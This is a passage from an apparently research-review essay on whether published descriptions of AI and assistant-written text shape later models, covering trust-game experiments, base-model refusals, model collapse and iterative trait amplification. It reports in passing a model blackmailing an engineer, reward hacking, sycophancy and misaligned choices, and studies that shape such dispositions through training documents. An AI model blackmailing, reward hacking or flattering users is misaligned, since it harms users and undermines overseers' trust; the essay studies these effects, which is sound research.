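Comparisons with the original model are harder to interpret. The original model sent \$1.54 to a stranger, while models trained on documents about exploitative users sent \$3.47, even though they expressed less trust on a questionnaire. Some part of the training apparently raised the amount sent regardless of what the documents were about, so comparisons between models trained on the matched collections are more informative.

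The researchers also varied how much of the training text was about exploitative users. When these documents made up 1 percent of the training tokens and ordinary web text the rest, models endorsed the claim that users are mostly exploitative 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after web text alone. That 1 percent contained only about 130 different documents, each repeated roughly three times. The amount of money the models sent to a stranger tracked the share of these documents less closely. They sent \$4.38 at 1 percent and \$3.51 when all the text was about exploitative users. The evidence at 1 percent is therefore stronger for what models say about users than for how they treat them.

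Kumar and colleagues also trained on much less text than Tice and colleagues. Their 1 percent share was less than half a million tokens out of roughly 43 million, while 1 percent in the earlier study was about 5.5 billion. A small number of documents can evidently have a large effect at the end of training. But the models had already been through post-training, and in most of the tests they received no further training that might have weakened the documents' influence. The results are therefore a poor guide to what 130 web pages would do in the middle of pretraining.

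When the team repeated the experiment with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, its beliefs and some of its behaviour changed in the same way. Models trained on helpful users sent \$3.40 to a stranger, while those trained on exploitative users sent \$1.10. But the distrustful models expected slightly more money back than the others did, and when they played against the unreliable device they sent less than the trusting models, whereas with Qwen they had sent more. In the fishing simulation, all the groups trained on helpful users exhausted the lake, but so did some groups of the original model. Descriptions of users therefore changed stated beliefs more reliably than they changed any particular behaviour.

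Post-training can also change a model's expectations about users, even when it mainly targets the assistant's answers. In an exploratory comparison of OLMo checkpoints, an early version that had learned basic conversation expected most users to just want to complete a task, while the final version expected most to want to advance their own goals. A developer might therefore unintentionally undo an expectation from pretraining or introduce a new one.

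### From misalignment to narrowing

This mechanism is not specific to misalignment. If a model can learn from prose that assistants answer in German or that users are dishonest, it can presumably learn that assistants respond to planning questions with scenarios. Some of the limits that OpenAI found also matter less for such a habit. Its documents failed to change behaviour in situations unlike the ones they described, which is a problem for making a model trustworthy in general. But the manager's guide would have its effect even if text about estimates changed only how a model handles estimates.

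Ordinary habits may also be easier to pass on because developers watch for them less closely. Anthropic noticed blackmail, tested for it and redesigned its training. A reluctance to give estimates is much less alarming, so developers may never look for it. However, post-training covers everyday questions far more thoroughly than situations where a model might blackmail an engineer. It may include few requests for a single estimate but many other direct questions with direct answers, and the model could generalise from those to giving estimates.

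The largest difference is in the documents. Tice and colleagues used thousands of documents for each situation, all with the same message, and many explained why the AI chose as it did. Real guides are scattered and contradict one another. One may advise asking for scenarios, another may explain how to get a single figure, and a third may cover a model that nobody uses any more. Many habits also never appear in descriptions. People write about assistants that refuse or flatter, but few guides mention that assistants compare time to a river. A later model could learn this comparison by imitating answers that earlier models wrote, but could hardly learn it from descriptions.

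Guides also usually name a product, so a rival's model might treat a guide to ChatGPT as information only about ChatGPT. Claude's behaviour changed with the name of the character it was playing, and Kutasov and colleagues found that even after training on documents about its constitution, the model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself. But Tice and colleagues got their effects with documents about many different AIs, so a model probably learns something about assistants in general when guides to several products describe the same habit.

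Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Complaints that assistants never give a straight answer could teach a model that assistants behave this way, or could make the habit easier to remove in post-training, as may have happened with the negative documents in two of these studies. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, documents about a Claude that never reward hacks reduced reward hacking but raised the share of responses in which the largest model thought about reward from 0.5 to 2.2 percent. The effect of instruction files is even harder to predict, because a rule only implies that agents break it, and none of these teams tested such implications.

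Finally, the rate of misaligned choices does not measure how varied a model's behaviour is. Positive documents cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, which made the model's choices more uniform, but on that task a good assistant's choices should be uniform. The result in *Social Priors* that is closest to narrowing involves requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose, where a model's judgement should vary. Most of the models judged these requests partly by what the user had asked for earlier, and were more suspicious after a series of exploitative requests. The models trained on descriptions of exploitative users assumed bad intent 99 percent of the time when they knew nothing about the user, and on average the user's history made no difference to their judgement.

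## Whether text written by assistants makes later base models act like assistants

A later base model can pick up a habit from descriptions of it, or by imitation if its training data includes answers that an earlier assistant wrote. The project manager's guide contains both, since its advice describes the habit and its sample answers show it. A model that learns to predict those answers also learns to write them.

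Most text that shows a behaviour also implies something about the character, so the two routes are hard to separate. *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes close to isolating description. It reports on models fine-tuned on 6,000 stories about human characters whose preferences show only in their manner. For example, a character might give good advice on spreadsheets while their body language suggests they dislike the task. The trained assistants picked up the dislikes and acted on them openly, which no character in the stories had done. A model that only imitated the characters would have learned to help with spreadsheets. The assistants picked up traits more often from characters who resembled an assistant.

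What a model learns by imitation depends on whether it can tell who wrote the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of people's answers to planning questions give a single figure, that no assistant's answers do, and that assistants write a share $s$ of all the answers in the data. If nothing distinguishes the two kinds of answer, a base model that reproduces its data gives a single figure with probability

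$$P(\text{figure}) = 0.6\,(1 - s)$$

This falls from 60 percent to 45 if assistants write a quarter of the answers. If the text does show who is answering, the model can distinguish people's answers from assistants' answers. It will still give a figure 60 percent of the time when writing as a person, and almost never when writing as an assistant, even if $s$ is tiny. Assistants' text could therefore shape the character that post-training builds on without changing the base model's ordinary writing.

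### November 2022 as a dividing line

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Older web pages contain almost no conversations with assistants like it, so a base model trained only on those pages can't have learned to act like an assistant by imitating them. Researchers can look for imitation by comparing such models with later ones, which requires no new training because the models already exist.

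Developers changed many other things at around the same time, including how they select web pages. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes a widely used quality filter whose examples of good text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from popular explanations on Reddit. Like Olmo 3's classifier, this filter may favour pages that sound like an assistant, even if people wrote them. Some developers also began to mix instructions and answers into pretraining, or to remove unsafe text from it. Later models are usually more capable too, so they may play an assistant better for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

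A model's release date is also a poor guide to the age of its training data. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a large open collection of web text, used only Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2022 and left out later ones partly to avoid text written by language models.

Other developers have had a reason to keep the newer pages. Hugging Face's team found that the latest crawls in *FineWeb*, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, produced strong models, and wondered whether AI-written text was helping. A rough indicator of such text rose steeply in recent crawls, but the team considered the test too simple to settle the question.

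### Base models that refuse

Base models can refuse harmful requests, although many researchers assumed that models learned to refuse only in fine-tuning. In an early comparison, *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the requests and the chat models 90 percent. Both groups refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models were not just producing apologies at random.

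Two of the base models, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, so their training data could have included its refusals from the web. The third model's data could not have, because the Common Crawl pages used to train Meta's LLaMA 1 7B date from 2017 to 2020, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023). But LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the requests, so the refusal rates give no evidence that training on ChatGPT's text made base models refuse.

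Qwen's and Gemma's refusals often sounded like a chat model's, while LLaMA 1's tended to be short and blunt. This difference would be expected if the newer models had learned an assistant's style from the web. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes only repeated the request, and Kissane and colleagues say this could explain the difference.

In a comment on the post, Lawrence Chan raised a further problem with the two newer models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. Alibaba reported that the pretraining data for Qwen2, the next generation, included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and Chan suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, which might make refusals more common among the remaining examples. Neither model was therefore a base model in the older sense of one trained on whatever the web contained, and Kissane and colleagues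 added this to their limitations. Without these two models, the study has no clean example from after ChatGPT's release.

A simpler explanation for the refusals is that people write about helpful characters too. In the same discussion, a commenter reported that Pythia 12B, another model trained on data from before ChatGPT, refused 13 percent of harmful requests. When the prompt first introduced a polite and helpful AI assistant, the model refused all of them, though often with replies that it did not understand or could not help. Another reader suggested that a base model would predict more scruples from an "assistant" than from a "henchman".

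*The Assistant Axis* (2026) supports this explanation. It identifies a direction in the internal activity of chat models that corresponds to the assistant character. Strengthening that direction in the matching base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, shifted their descriptions of themselves towards helpful kinds of people. The paper concludes that the assistant comes mostly from human characters the base model learned before post-training, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. A later base model could therefore act like an assistant even if its training data contained no text written by assistants.

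### "As an AI language model"

A stock phrase such as "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings" is better evidence of imitation than a refusal, because people had little reason to write it before such models existed. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) looked for the point in training at which models learn to complete this phrase. She compared Pythia-410M, whose training corpus predates ChatGPT, with OLMo 2 1B, a predecessor of Olmo 3 whose training data she expected to include chatbot transcripts and writing about chatbots. Using copies that both developers had published from throughout training, she tested 34 stages of Pythia and 32 of the OLMo base model.

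One test used the unfinished sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have", with six possible next words. Šekrst predicted that OLMo 2 would learn to favour words like "feelings" as it trained on more text from the era of assistants, but it didn't. After four trillion tokens, it gave "feelings" a probability of 0.13 percent and "access" 96 percent. Pythia ended at 0.5 percent for "feelings" and 94 percent for "access". Both models seem to have completed the sentence the way people usually complete "I don't have". In Dolma, the corpus that Šekrst used to represent OLMo 2's training data, "I don't have access" is about 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings".

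Supervised fine-tuning then raised the probability of "feelings" almost 200-fold, to 25 percent. The table gives Šekrst's results for OLMo 2 as percentages. Its last two rows show how often the model wrote as an AI on a broader set of prompts about inner life, with and without the hidden markers that mark whose turn it is in a chat.

| Measure | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Released assistant |
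|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "feelings" | 0.1 | 24.6 | 23.1 | 21.3 |
| Probability of "access" | 96.3 | 24.2 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Writes as an AI, plain text | 1.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Writes as an AI, chat format | not tested | 31.1 | 33.5 | 33.8 |

The difference in the training text is even larger. "As an AI language model" appears 742 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens and 1,737 times in the 0.65 billion tokens of fine-tuning examples, so it is more than 9,000 times as frequent in the examples.

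Šekrst explains the result by distinguishing a character that a model can depict from a policy that it follows. The OLMo base model could write a chatbot's lines in a story. Across all its stages, 74 percent of the passages in which it wrote as an AI came from prompts that began a story about a chatbot. It rarely spoke as an AI when given only a question. After fine-tuning, speaking as an AI became a policy that the model followed by default when the format marked the turn as the assistant's. Without those markers, the released assistant wrote as an AI only 5 percent of the time.

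### How much the failed prediction proves

The failed prediction is weaker evidence against imitation than it appears, because OLMo 2 was trained on very little text from after ChatGPT's release. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens in the model's pretraining mix, about 95 percent, came from DataComp-LM's filtered web pages, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) confirms that the 1B model used this mix. Šekrst acknowledges that Dolma is only a proxy for OLMo 2's data, but the difference matters a great deal here because DataComp-LM's collection stops at 2022 and was meant to exclude the text whose effect she wanted to measure.

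So she is mostly comparing two models from before the line. Her comparison doesn't show what a base model would learn from the web of 2026, where about a quarter of pages may contain AI text.

A base model can be trained on instructions and answers without learning a chatbot's stock phrases. OLMo 2's midtraining pool includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of task instructions and answers, yet the probability of "feelings" stayed at or below about 0.2 percent throughout midtraining. Qwen's instruction data may have had more effect if AI assistants wrote it.

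*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) adds a little evidence from a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its test, a user offers the model a harmful task and a harmless one, with a coin flip to decide between them, and the model predicts which result the user will report. The base model treats the coin as fair, while the post-trained model leans towards the result that leads to the harmless task, so this preference evidently came from post-training. But a base model has no reason to apply an assistant's preferences when predicting what a user will say, however much assistant-written text it was trained on.

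The feedback loop can operate despite the distinction between a character and a policy, because post-training builds a policy from a character the base model can already depict. In the experiments on descriptions of AI, some differences between base models remained after post-training.

People who publish an assistant's text also often leave out the question and the turn markers. A later model may then learn the text as ordinary prose, as in the first case of the estimates example. The model's ordinary writing could drift towards an assistant's style even if it never claimed to be an AI, and a test for one stock phrase would not detect that drift.

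### The Narcissus Hypothesis

Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, looked for a broader drift. They propose that models become more eager to please as people's exchanges with earlier models fill the training data. To test this, they collected published personality scores for 31 models released between 2019 and 2024. They combined the scores into a measure of social desirability bias, the tendency to present oneself in a way that others will approve of:

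$$\text{SDB} = \frac{(O + C + A) - (N + E) + 2}{5}$$

The letters stand for openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, neuroticism and extraversion, each scored from 0 to 1. The measure rose by about 0.047 a year, and the trend was highly significant.

Post-training explains this trend at least as well. Four of the five oldest models in the collection, including GPT-3, had not been trained as assistants, whereas most of the later ones had. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by post-training GPT-3, scored 3.87 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with GPT-3's 3.30. It came out ten months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's answers on the web can't explain the increase. On a different test, scored out of 100, the base version of Llama 2 7B got 53 and the chat version got 76. The trend in agreeableness would take four years to produce a gap that large. Mistral 7B is an exception, with 74 for the base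 version and 72 for the chat version.

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of pairs. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, they gave a questionnaire to 67 base models and their post-trained versions. One scale measures how far a model describes itself as warm, absorbed and finding meaning in things. The post-trained version scored higher in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rose at all 11 organisations. Some of this difference may come from the format, since the base models could only answer with a number while the post-trained ones answered in a chat. The scale also measures something different from social desirability. Still, adding more post-trained models to a collection would probably raise its average score on this scale, even if no model had learned from another.

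The trend would support the hypothesis only if it appeared when base models were considered separately, and the few in Cadei and Internò's collection don't clearly show whether it does. The base version of Llama 3 8B scored 71.5 for agreeableness, 18 points more than Llama 2's, which fits the hypothesis. But Mistral's base model, released only two months after Llama 2, scored 74, so differences between developers can be as large as the apparent change over time.

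The scores also come from several questionnaires, which different researchers ran in different ways. Cadei and Internò recommend repeating the same tests on every model, and note that developers often don't disclose how they trained their models. An agreeable answer on a questionnaire may also be weak evidence of whether a model would flatter a user at the expense of the truth.

### What a clean test would need

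Training the same model several times on corpora that differ only in their share of assistant-written text would avoid all these confounders. A master's thesis, *Studying the impacts of pre-training using ChatGPT generated text on downstream tasks* (Anand, 2023), did something close to this at a small scale. It trained one copy of the language model RoBERTa on news articles by journalists and another on ChatGPT's versions of the same articles. Both did about equally well at judging film reviews, finding names and answering questions about a passage, and they showed no significant difference in gender bias. But RoBERTa learns by filling in missing words and doesn't hold conversations, so this experiment could not test whether it had become more like an assistant.

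A modern version could start from web pages older than ChatGPT and replace a known share of them with text written by an assistant, perhaps 0, 1, 10 and 30 percent in different copies of the corpus. The replacements would need to match the originals in subject and length. Comparing crawls from 2022 and 2026 instead would mix the effect of assistants with four years of changes in what people write about. The quality filter would have to run before the replacement, since it might otherwise favour the assistant's pages and change the rest of the corpus. Each share would also need several training runs to show how much results vary by chance.

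Some copies should get people's answers to the same questions, in the same question-and-answer layout. If those copies became equally assistant-like, the layout would be the cause. Other copies should get the assistant's answers with the labels removed, to test whether unmarked text changes how the model writes in general.

Researchers would then have to test each copy twice, once as a base model and again after identical post-training. To detect narrowing, the tests should measure how varied the answers are, as well as how often the model refuses or calls itself an AI. The manager's question would be a good one to include. If the base models gave single estimates less often as the share of assistant text rose, but the finished assistants all gave them equally often, then the base models would have learned to imitate assistants and post-training would have overridden the effect.

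## Whether narrowing grows from one generation to the next

A later model can copy a habit without strengthening it. Suppose an assistant avoids single estimates in 20 percent of its planning answers, and the next model learns from those answers. The habit has passed on if the next model also avoids them 20 percent of the time, and it has grown if the rate rises to 30 percent. The fifth premise of the loop covers both outcomes, but only growth could lead from a slight reluctance to a model that never gives a single estimate.

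A habit can grow by chance, because each generation learns from a limited sample of the last one's text. It can also grow because something pushes every generation in the same direction, such as raters who always prefer the same kind of answer. The theory of model collapse starts with the first cause, chance in sampling.

### How repeated sampling loses variety

In a simple example, a model compares time to a river with probability $p$ and to a thief the rest of the time. People publish $n$ of its answers, and the next model learns the exact proportions in that sample. If $K$ of them use the river, the next model will use it with probability $p' = K/n$. On average $p'$ equals $p$, but it varies from one sample to another with variance $p(1-p)/n$.

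The product $p(1-p)$ is a convenient measure of variety. It is the variance of a single answer if a river counts as 1 and a thief as 0, so it is largest when the two are equally likely and zero when one has taken over. Its expected value in the next generation is

$$E[p'(1-p')] = E[p'] - E[p'^2] = p - \left(p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right) = p(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The expected variance therefore shrinks by the factor $1 - 1/n$ in every generation. It halves in about 69 generations with 100 answers per generation, and in about 690,000 with a million, so sampling error alone would hardly affect common answers in a large corpus.

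Rare answers can disappear much sooner. An image that appears in 1 percent of answers has a 37 percent chance of being missing from a sample of 100, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Once it is missing, this simple model can never produce it again.

Sampling error doesn't favour any particular answer, though. If river starts at 60 percent, it has a 60 percent chance of eventually becoming the only answer, and thief has a 40 percent chance. Repeated sampling can explain why a model loses variety, but not why avoiding estimates would be the habit that grows.

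### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2024) made this a public concern. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. It identifies sampling error as the main cause. Further error can arise if the model is unable to represent the data exactly or the training procedure does not find the best fit.

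Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles, and trained the next generation on the continuations. When they gave the ninth generation a passage about medieval church towers, it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Some of the decline probably came from beam search, which the researchers used to generate the text. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities, so it consistently favours common wording. The decline was also smaller than the jackrabbit example suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that when none of the original articles were kept, the models' error on real text rose at first and then levelled off at about 12.5 to 50 percent above the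 first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10 percent of the originals into each round, performance fell only slightly.

### What happens when developers keep old data

Developers normally keep their old text when they collect more. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by pretraining sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The stories each model generated either replaced the previous training data or were added to it. Error on held-out stories rose with every round of replacement, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

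The team also proved a version of this for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round adds some random error. If new data replaces old, every round's error counts in full. If data accumulates, the new batch in round $i$ is only $1/i$ of the total, and its contribution to the squared error is proportional to $1/i^2$. The two totals after $n$ rounds behave like

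$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1 = n \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After 100 rounds, the first total is 100 and the second is still below 1.64. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the team tried replacing the old data with a purely synthetic set that grew at the same rate. The error grew more slowly than with ordinary replacement, but it had no upper limit.

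Variety can shrink even when error stays bounded. In a further experiment with a model that generates pictures of faces, accumulation kept major differences such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can also end up worse than one trained only on real data.

It is unclear how much human text is enough to prevent collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that a small fixed proportion of real data does not stop it, but a large enough amount does. The 10 percent that Shumailov and colleagues kept limited the damage, but only over a small number of generations.

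The disagreement is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The team that ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the plateau as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. The definitions relevant to the feedback loop are those about the loss of variety and of rare content. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the loss of rare content a real threat, though they think developers can readily avoid the most catastrophic scenarios.

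### A fault in some experiments

Reused random numbers may have caused some of the fastest losses of variety. A program that runs a language model uses random numbers to choose each token, and it generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that vLLM, a widely used program of this kind, gives requests in a batch the same random numbers if they share a seed. If researchers also reuse the seed in every generation, the same numbers recur each time. Training makes the tokens chosen by chance in one generation more probable, and the same random numbers then favour those tokens again in the next.

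Liu and Han trained the small model StableLM-2-1.6B on its own text for three generations. The share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 with a repeated seed, but only to 0.95 with a new seed for each generation. Seven models from five families all lost variety quickly with the repeated seed but kept it when each request had its own seed.

This fault can't explain the results of Shumailov and colleagues, because beam search doesn't normally use random numbers. But Liu and Han found signs of it in the published data of another peer-reviewed study of model collapse. Even with the fault fixed, five of the eight models they tested drifted slowly and three became incoherent within three generations, although their word sequences remained varied.

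### Drift and selection

The text that people publish is not a random sample of what models write. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) separates the effect of random sampling (drift) from the effect of choosing what to publish (selection). His mathematical model uses n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it.

In the simplest version, each generation replaces a share $\alpha$ of the public text with $M$ words from the current model. If some group of rare words makes up a share $\mu$ of the text, its share $\mu'$ in the next generation satisfies

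$$E[\mu'] = \mu, \qquad \text{Var}(\mu') = \frac{\alpha^2 \mu(1-\mu)}{M}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, this is the same as the river and thief calculation. When a generation replaces only a quarter of the text, the variance is a sixteenth as large, so drift removes variety a sixteenth as fast.

The way text is selected for publication can increase narrowing or limit it. Riis calls publication descriptive if it simply passes on what the models produce, and normative if it rewards quality, correctness or novelty. Under descriptive publication, the public text settles into patterns that a model with a short memory can reproduce completely, so looking further ahead no longer helps. Riis proves that, under certain normative rules, the text keeps structure that such a model can't reproduce.

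But a filter can also reduce variety. Riis ran the loop on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using a model based on three-word sequences. With no filter, rare sequences disappeared over ten generations and the text became more generic. When a filter steered the model away from word sequences it had no data for, the model retained more three-word sequences, but its text became more repetitive.

The project manager's guide is a product of selection because it leaves out the requests for estimates that failed. Similar guides would all leave out such failures, so the effect would add up instead of averaging out. Riis does not claim that modern language models follow the dynamics of n-gram models, and the theory gives no estimate of how strong the effect is in practice.

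### A toy model of growth

A simple model can show how strong the push would have to be. All of its numbers are invented for illustration. Let $h$ be the rate of the habit in unadjusted text, meaning text that doesn't reflect any released model. Let $m$ be the share of the corpus that reflects the latest released model, and let $k$ be the factor by which post-training multiplies the habit. If the rate in the corpus for generation $t$ is $c_t$, the released model shows the habit at a rate of $kc_t$, and the next corpus has a rate of

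$$c_{t+1} = (1-m)h + mkc_t$$

The rate stops changing when $c_{t+1}$ equals $c_t$, which gives the steady state

$$c^* = \frac{(1-m)h}{1-km}$$

as long as $km$ is below 1. The table uses $h = 10$ percent and $k = 1.5$. Its last column replaces the fixed multiplier with a gentler assumption, explained below.

| Share reflecting the released model ($m$) | Habit in the corpus | Habit in the released model | Habit in the corpus if post-training multiplies the odds |
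|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.30 | 12.7% | 19.1% | 12.2% |
| 0.44 | 16.5% | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| 2/3 | 70% (ceiling) | 100% | 27.5% |

At $m = 0.30$, the loop raises the released model's rate from 15 to 19 percent, where it stays. At $m = 2/3$, $km$ reaches 1, so the rate has no steady state below the ceiling. The rate in the corpus rises by 3.3 points a generation until, after 17 generations, the released model shows the habit every time. With a larger $m$, this happens sooner.

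Text by people who have adjusted to the released model raises $m$ even though no model wrote it. Suppose models wrote 30 percent of the corpus, and such people wrote a fifth of the remaining 70 percent. Then $m$ is $0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44$, and the habit settles at 16.5 percent of the corpus instead of 12.7. This assumes that their text shows the habit as often as the model's does. Text by people who deliberately avoid the habit would lower the rate.

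The result depends heavily on $k$. If $k$ is 1, the steady state is $h$ for any $m$ below 1, so copying alone doesn't raise a habit above its rate in unadjusted text, and a habit that starts higher falls back to that rate. If post-training halves the habit, its rate settles below $h$. A habit therefore grows through the loop only if post-training, or selection by the people who publish, keeps increasing it.

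A fixed multiplier is also unrealistic for common habits, since multiplying a rate of 80 percent by 1.5 would give 120 percent. If post-training multiplied the odds by 1.5 instead, an 80 percent rate would rise to about 86 percent. The last column of the table shows the results with this change, which barely differ for small $m$. At $m = 2/3$, however, the habit settles at 27.5 percent of the corpus instead of 70. The runaway growth comes from assuming that post-training multiplies the rates of common and rare habits by the same factor.

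The right value of $m$ is uncertain too. AI text probably made up less than 4 percent of the Common Crawl pages used for Olmo 3, before filtering. At $m = 0.04$, the habit would settle at 10.2 percent of the corpus, almost no change. But if a model learns how assistants behave mainly from text by and about assistants, the relevant $m$ is the AI-written share of that text, which could be close to 1.

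Keeping old data slows a consistent push but does not stop it. Suppose the first corpus is entirely unadjusted, no fresh human text arrives, and every released model adds a batch of the same size. With the fixed multiplier, the rate changes from one corpus to the next by

$$c_{n+1} = c_n \cdot \frac{n+k}{n+1}$$

With $k = 1.5$, the habit rises from 10 percent of the first corpus to 12.5 percent of the second and about 25 percent of the tenth, and keeps rising. If each batch replaced the previous one, it would reach 100 percent by the seventh corpus. The proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues concerns random errors, which partly cancel out in a way that a preference shared by every developer's raters would not.

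### Training models repeatedly on their own traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether traits grow when models learn from their predecessors, in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The researchers gave models one of seven traits: a mystical and effusive tone, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misalignment, a low opinion of humanity, or pessimism about NVIDIA shares. Each model then generated training data for the next.

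Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait. In the main experiments, every cycle started from the same original model, so the trait could be passed on only through the data.

When the data consisted of chat answers, amplification was rare and depended on small details. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that began with 24 examples but nearly vanished by the sixth cycle in one that began with 26. Larger amounts of data helped a trait persist but did not make it grow. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the mystical tone stayed roughly constant, and with enough data it could last at least 20 cycles.

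In the document experiments, which are closer to the web channel, base models wrote free-form documents and the next base models trained on them. The team tested only three of the traits this way, since the others are hard to define for documents. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials, or about 4 percent.

Even the successful chat experiments were hard to repeat. Using the same starting model but new random seeds, the team reproduced the growth of sycophancy in five of ten attempts and that of superstitious optimism in none of ten. When they also retrained the starting model, every attempt failed. Amplification with documents was somewhat more robust and sometimes persisted when the training settings changed.

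When traits did grow, the text usually got worse. The superstitious model ended up producing little except lucky emojis, and the misaligned one became terse and repetitive. A developer would probably notice such problems and not release the model. But they would be less likely to notice a habit like avoiding estimates, which could become much more common while every answer remained well written.

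The exception was preference tuning, with the preferred answers taken from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Traits grew across a wide range of settings, often with little loss of coherence, when each cycle continued from the previous model, but this growth mostly vanished when each cycle started again from the original model.

The first of these results is partly built into the set-up, because every cycle rewarded the model for moving further from the original. The scenario is still plausible, since a company could keep updating one model while its users keep preferring the latest version's flattery or optimism. A trait can also grow without narrowing the model's output. In the experiments on superstitious optimism, output at first became less predictable as the trait grew, and became more predictable only in runs where coherence broke down badly.

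Unlike the toy model, these experiments did not combine imitation with a further push in every generation, as the feedback loop would. The runs on chats and documents tested only imitation, so it isn't surprising that traits mostly persisted or faded. The preference runs tested a push, but had no separate stage of learning from a predecessor's published text. Roe and colleagues also used small datasets with no human text, fairly extreme examples of each trait, and only 12 test questions per trait.

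### How the human text affects the outcome

Real corpora contain human text, and its properties seem to matter. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations with models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh base model on posts from an accumulating pool, then added new posts by the model and by people. On a large collection of tweets, quality and variety barely changed when models wrote one sixteenth of the new posts. The losses grew as that share rose to a half, and levelled off at higher shares.

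The losses also varied between datasets. One collection of Reddit posts lost both quality and variety, while another lost little of either. To find out why, the team split four datasets into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each. Clusters with more varied wording tended to deteriorate more, and those with higher-quality text tended to deteriorate less. Clusters with a wider range of meanings tended to lose less quality. These are correlations, so changing any of these properties might not change the outcome.

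When the researchers trained models on Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text together, changes in each kind of text depended mostly on the human text of that kind. Only 3 of the 21 statistically significant relationships were between different sources. A habit in planning guides might therefore spread through later models' planning advice without affecting their fiction, although the models in the study had clear instructions about which kind of text to write.

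A final experiment used tweets by US senators, mixed to give different political leanings. Strongly left-wing and right-wing mixtures became more moderate over the generations. A moderately left-wing mixture moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one became left-leaning. One would expect this if every chain were pulled towards the same left-leaning position, and the fresh base model in each generation could have caused that pull. In the toy model, $k$ would then be above 1 for some starting points and below 1 for others, so a habit could grow for a while and then stop well before the ceiling.

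Kovač and colleagues left people's reactions out of their chains. They point out that people might stop using a model that writes poorly, which would weaken the loop, and that synthetic text might change how people write, which could strengthen it.

### Fixed and closed loops

In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) studied models that keep learning while in use. They compared training on text from a fixed model with training on text that changes as the model learns. In the closed loop, a model writes a 1,024-token passage, updates itself on it, and writes the next one. In the fixed version, a frozen copy of the original model writes every passage, and a second copy learns from them.

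The researchers measured how well each model predicted human-written text, compared with a model that wrote its own passages but discarded the updates. After 105 passages, the closed loop had raised the smallest model's error by 3.01 nats, so it gave the actual next token about a twentieth of the probability it otherwise would have. With a frozen writer, the error rose by only 0.05 nats. Freezing the writer removed more than 98 percent of the added error in both of the model sizes tested this way. The learner was still training on synthetic text, so most of the harm came from the feedback.

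Human text could interrupt the loop if it arrived often enough. When the team replaced 33 of the 105 passages with human text at regular intervals, only about 6 percent of the harm remained, compared with about 60 percent when it grouped the same amount of human text into bursts.

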